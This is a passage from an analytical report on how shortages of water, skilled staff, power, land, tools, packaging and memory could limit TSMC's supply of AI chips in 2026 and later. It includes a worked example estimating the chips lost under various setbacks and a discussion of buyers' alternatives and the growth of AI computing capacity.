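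Both are partly true. Customers want more chips than TSMC can make, so it would surely have built some of this capacity in Taiwan. In September 2026 industry leaders urged Taiwan's technology companies to move from concentrating production at home to a "made with Taiwan" model, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026). They cited AI demand and geopolitical pressure as reasons, but access to foreign workers is another good one.

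The number of people sent abroad is manageable. If TSMC sent 500 people from Taiwan to each of the five or six plants under way abroad, the total would be 2,500 to 3,000, about as many as leave the company in a normal year. But most would be experienced engineers and managers, whom TSMC also needs to open 13 plants in Taiwan and train the recruits there. The plants abroad therefore ease the shortage of technicians and junior engineers but worsen the shortage of experienced people, probably until late this decade, when more of the early assignments should have ended and local staff abroad should be able to start up new fabs with less help.

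Even then, expansion abroad will do little to relieve the teams in Taiwan that develop each new node and raise its yield. Some of their work could eventually move to the planned research centre in Arizona, but for now every advanced fab, in Taiwan or abroad, depends on those teams.

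## How the shortages could limit the supply of AI chips

In 2026, TSMC could not make as many chips as its customers wanted. The company and the analysts who follow it talked mostly about fabs, chipmaking machines and packaging, and neither water nor staff was the main limit on AI chips. A severe drought could still cut output suddenly for weeks or months. Over several years, a shortage of skilled people would probably reduce output more than a drought would, because it could delay the new fabs that TSMC needs to catch up with demand.

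### How far demand exceeds supply

At the shareholders' meeting on June 4, 2026, Wei said that "demand is high, and we can only produce so much" (The News International, *AI demand is so high 'we can only produce so much'*, 2026). He expected TSMC to need a long time to catch up (Morales, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, 2026).

Wei has not given a figure for the gap between demand and supply. On TSMC's July earnings call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought all the analysts listening assumed that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50 per cent above supply. He asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". If demand were 40 per cent above supply, TSMC would be meeting about 71 per cent of demand.

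The gap has lasted even though TSMC is growing fast. In October the company forecast that its 2026 sales would rise by 44 per cent in US dollars, Focus Taiwan reported. Wei said the same day that customers were still raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. In December, with the heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials present, he named a shortage of chipmaking tools as the root cause, according to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*.

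Some of the demand may not be real. Wei said on the July call that he believed every customer was honest about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Two cloud companies might each order chips to serve business that only one of them will win. TSMC therefore checks its customers' progress on their data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

TSMC's own caution also contributed to the shortage. Its capital spending fell from about US$36 billion in 2022 to about US$30 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Since a fab takes two to three years to build, those budgets largely determined how many wafers TSMC could make in 2026.

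### What a lack of water or people would do

A drought threatens fabs that are already running. If the government ordered cuts, TSMC would first save water, then use water from its tanks and trucks. If that were not enough, it would have to stop some production. Output would recover once the rain came.

Much of a fab's water use is fixed, so making slightly fewer wafers would save little water. A fab that had run out of other ways to save water might therefore have to close whole production lines to save a modest amount.

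There is no evidence that this has happened at TSMC, even in the 2021 drought. The nearest example is Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, which shut down in February 2021 when a winter storm disrupted its power and other utilities. The fab took more than a month to return to normal, and Samsung said about 71,000 wafers were affected. The shutdown shows how expensive a sudden stop can be, but a storm gives much less warning than a falling reservoir.

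A shortage of workers affects chip supply more slowly than a shortage of water. A fab may open late because there are too few builders to connect its tools, or it may open on time but take longer to reach a good yield. Research on the next node may also fall behind schedule. These losses are hard to measure because no factory visibly stops.

The only documented case of a staff shortage delaying a TSMC fab is the first one in Arizona, where the delay was probably a matter of months. Any such effect in Taiwan is an inference. According to 张's translation of the October call, the first of the new 3 nm fabs in Tainan is on schedule and the second Arizona fab is slightly ahead. A shortage of staff may still have made TSMC plan fewer fabs or later dates, but the company has not said so.

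### A worked example

A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale:

**AI chips a month = wafers a month × usable chips per wafer**

*TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm production had reached as much as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026, including those for phone and computer chips. If 40 per cent of the wafers were for AI processors, that would be 70,000 a month. At 8 square centimetres each, about 60 processors would fit on a wafer, and a yield of 67 per cent would leave 40 that work. TSMC would then make 2.8 million AI chips a month, or 33.6 million a year. Many AI products contain two such chips, so the number of finished products would be lower.

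Suppose also that a new fab is designed for 30,000 wafers a month, with the same 40 per cent used for AI chips. The table compares four possible setbacks.

| Setback | AI chips lost | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water ruins a tenth of the wafers in one fab | 144,000 | 0.4% |
| All 3 nm output falls by 10% for one month | 280,000 | 0.8% |
| Yield is 60% instead of 67% for three months | 840,000 | 2.5% |
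| The new fab opens three months late | 1,440,000 | 4.3% |

The late fab reduces output by about five times as many chips as the one-month cut. A 10 per cent cut would have to last five months to reduce output as much, and the tightest water restrictions of 2021 lasted about two months.

Most of the loss from a late fab comes well after the planned opening date. If the fab takes a year to build up steadily to full output, only about 180,000 of the 1.44 million lost chips would have been made in the first three months after that date. The rest of the shortfall comes over the following year, because the fab runs three months behind schedule until it reaches full output.

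The contamination row is for a fab assumed to start 30,000 wafers a month and take three months to finish each one, so it holds about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Ruining a tenth of them destroys 9,000, of which 3,600 are for AI. Yield matters more, because a drop of 7 percentage points for three months reduces output by three times as many chips as the one-month cut, even though all the machines keep running.

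These results depend on the assumptions. If the new fab made only AI chips, a three-month delay would reduce supply by 3.6 million chips. If a drought shut down half of TSMC's 3 nm production for a month, the loss would be 1.4 million, about the same as from the fab delay in the table. A cut that deep would be far worse than anything Taiwan's chipmakers faced in 2021.

### What could soften the loss

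Stocks of finished AI chips would help for a short time, but customers may hold few of them. Demand is so high that they have little reason to store chips, and TSMC tries to prevent stockpiling. TSMC's own inventory at the end of September was equal to 82 days of its costs, but much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers and materials. A company with a month's supply in storage could easily absorb a 10 per cent cut, but one that installs chips as soon as they arrive would notice the cut within weeks.

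TSMC could also protect the supply of AI chips by making fewer other chips. In the example, a 10 per cent cut removes 17,500 wafers in a month. If AI customers lost none of them, other customers would lose a sixth of their 105,000 wafers. TSMC could make this change quickly by choosing which wafers to hold back, provided that AI and other chips shared the same fabs. Replacing a ruined AI wafer would take months, because a half-made phone chip cannot be turned into an AI processor.

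Even in normal times, TSMC shifts production between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and Wei said in July that it was working with customers to balance the supply of different kinds of processor. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had recently obtained more 3 nm capacity for its chip designers, but that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity. A shortage would probably hurt small AI companies more than Nvidia.

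How much lost production TSMC can make up later depends on its spare capacity. In early 2019 a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print patterns, ruined enough wafers to cut TSMC's quarterly revenue by about US$550 million. The company expected to replace most of them in the next quarter because a weak chip market had left it with spare capacity. In 2026 its newest fabs were full, so any replacement wafers would have delayed another customer's order.

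### Power and land

Lai's assurance on electricity is weak evidence about the future, because it describes the grid before TSMC's next fabs open. Wei said in June that TSMC uses nearly 10 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積電貢獻25%稅收 對社會責任仍要加大* (2026). The company's total consumption, including its plants abroad, averages about 3.3 gigawatts. If that grew by 12 per cent a year, TSMC would need roughly another 3.3 gigawatts within six years, day and night. On a grid with 30 gigawatts of demand and a 20 per cent reserve, this would use up more than half of the spare capacity unless Taiwan built more. Solar panels would help little in the evening. Lai did promise more construction, but whether the reserve holds depends on that construction keeping pace with demand.

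Taiwan also depends on imported gas for about half of its power, and it stores less than two weeks' supply. It closed its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. A blockade or a long interruption to shipping could therefore affect every fab on the island far sooner than a drought would.

Power cuts have stopped TSMC's fabs, but droughts have not. In April 2021, during the drought, construction workers in Tainan's science park cut an underground cable, and part of a TSMC fab lost power for several hours. In January 2026, when an analyst asked about power for AI, TSMC's management said its first concern was Taiwan's electricity supply, according to statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a machine-translated account of that month's call.

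Lai's claim about land is better supported. If each of the 13 plants TSMC is building in Taiwan needed 20 hectares, they would need 260 hectares in total. That is a fifth of the 1,305 hectares the government says it provided over ten years, although other companies occupy much of that land. TSMC also added a second new 3 nm fab in Tainan at short notice.

Particular sites can still cause problems. In 2023 TSMC dropped plans to expand in Longtan after residents opposed losing their land. In 2024 it paused work on one packaging plant in Chiayi because builders had found possible archaeological remains, and went ahead with the plant next to it. In both cases TSMC built elsewhere, so the lack of a site delayed and inconvenienced it but did not stop the whole project.

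### Machines, packaging and memory

A finished AI chip needs a processor, memory and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of these sets the total:

**finished AI chips = the smallest of processor, packaging and memory supply**

Suppose TSMC can make processors for 100 products in a given period, but there is packaging for only 90 and memory for 95. Losing 5 per cent of the processors would not reduce output at first, because the remaining 95 would still exceed packaging capacity. A new wafer fab would not raise output either until packaging capacity grew. The losses in the worked example therefore apply only if wafers are the limit.

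Packaging was one of the tightest limits in 2026, and Chen reported that it was still in short supply in September, along with 3 nm and 2 nm wafers. Testing equipment was also scarce. Wei said some new products needed so much more testing that TSMC had to spend more on testers.

Memory chips were also in short supply. Memory makers expected the shortage and the price rises to last at least into the first half of 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *AI掀缺貨潮史上首見 記憶體廠砸6744億元台灣擴產*. In response, they were investing more than NT$674 billion (about US$21 billion) in plants in Taiwan. Those plants will compete with TSMC for engineers, builders and water.

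A shortage of chipmaking machines limits both wafer production and packaging. According to Wang, Wei said in June that toolmakers blamed their own suppliers for a lack of components. An analyst on the July call said that ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, had announced that month that it would expand its capacity for 2028. Wei has an obvious reason to blame the toolmakers, since he would otherwise have to admit that TSMC ordered too little. But his complaint is consistent with the company's acknowledgement in October that equipment was scarce.

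Wei also listed power and upstream suppliers among the bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). He didn't include water or engineers in that list, although he raised worries about future engineers at the same shareholders' meeting.

Financial analysts seem to have viewed the limits similarly. Eleven asked questions on the July call, about subjects such as packaging, spending, rival foundries and power for data centres, but none asked about water or staff. In October Laura Chen of Citigroup asked about power, funding, memory, packaging materials and lasers, but not about either of the concerns Wei raised in Pingtung. Analysts can overlook slow problems such as a shortage of engineers. Still, their job is to forecast TSMC's output, and they did not treat either shortage as a reason to lower their estimates for 2026.

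Late deliveries of chipmaking machines may be hiding the shortage of workers, because a fab that is still waiting for machines doesn't yet need everyone who will install and run them. If toolmakers catch up around 2028, TSMC will need more crews and engineers at once, and staff could then become the tightest limit on supply. That would fit Wei's view that talent is the shortage that will last.

### What buyers could do instead

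Buyers cannot avoid TSMC by choosing another brand of AI chip. Nvidia and AMD rely on it, as do Google and Amazon for the chips they design themselves. To reduce their dependence, these companies would need another foundry, and only Samsung and Intel are realistic choices for advanced processors outside China.

Wei says switching to another foundry takes about five years, including learning the technology, making test chips and preparing capacity. He has a commercial interest in making a switch sound difficult, and five years is probably too long for a company that has already worked with Samsung or Intel. But even an experienced design team would need to redo much of the chip for a different process, which typically takes a year or two, and then wait months for the first wafers.

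Some customers have started turning to TSMC's rivals. Tesla signed a US$16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025 for AI chips from its new fab in Texas, with large-scale production expected to take at least two years. An analyst on TSMC's July call said several American companies were talking to its rivals. Wei seems unworried about Samsung. In June he recalled that TSMC's South Korean competitor had set a goal 20 years earlier of catching up within ten years, and he called its present ambition "a pipe dream". Intel is in an awkward position as a rival because it still buys advanced chips from TSMC. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June that it would continue to do so, the Taipei Times reported.

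Using another company for packaging is quicker, because TSMC can still make the processor. Intel's EMIB-T technology is the main alternative to CoWoS. Switching packaging companies would help while packaging is the tightest limit on supply, but not if a drought had stopped TSMC's wafer production.

Buyers with enough money could also pay for their own fab. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC was discussing in October how it might use the capacity. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it was involved in. The project would therefore add buildings and machines but still depend on TSMC's engineers, at least for a while.

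In a drought lasting a few months, none of this would be ready in time. Buyers would have to keep old chips running longer, rent computing power from someone with a surplus, or use AI models that need less of it.

### The price and pace of AI computing

TSMC has mostly avoided large price rises in response to the shortage. Wei said on the July call that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers could not survive it. But the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told the BBC in June that costs were rising and did not rule out higher prices, according to TechNews' *台積電財務長接受 BBC 專訪* (2026).

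A modest increase in wafer prices would hardly affect AI companies. Press estimates put the price of a 3 nm wafer at around US$20,000, or US$500 for each of the 40 usable chips in the example. If TSMC raised the price by 10 per cent, a product with two of these chips would cost US$100 more to make, which is about 0.3 per cent of the price of a US$30,000 AI accelerator. Scarcity matters much more, because buyers who cannot get enough chips will pay the companies that design them or rent them out far more than the chips cost to make.

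The effect on the pace of AI depends on how fast computing power is growing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 per cent of the capacity at the end of a year is less than a year old. Even if the AI chips in the worked example were the world's entire supply, the late fab would leave total capacity only about 3 per cent lower. Normal growth would make up that loss in about nine days, and the loss from the one-month cut in about two days.

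A lasting slowdown would be far more serious. If growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.8-fold a year, after three years the world would have almost 40 per cent less AI computing power than if growth had not slowed. A staff shortage could cause that by itself only if it delayed many fabs or held back several generations of chips.

New fabs may also matter more in future than they have so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the computing power of leading AI systems had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. AI chip designers could get many of the extra wafers by taking a larger share of TSMC's output, but that can't continue indefinitely. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. As less capacity remains to be taken from phones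 and other products, growth in the number of AI chips will depend more on how quickly TSMC can build and staff new fabs.

Better software can make up for some missing chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of using a language model of a given ability had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that drop. But companies usually use the savings to run larger models or serve more people, so they still want as many chips as they can get.
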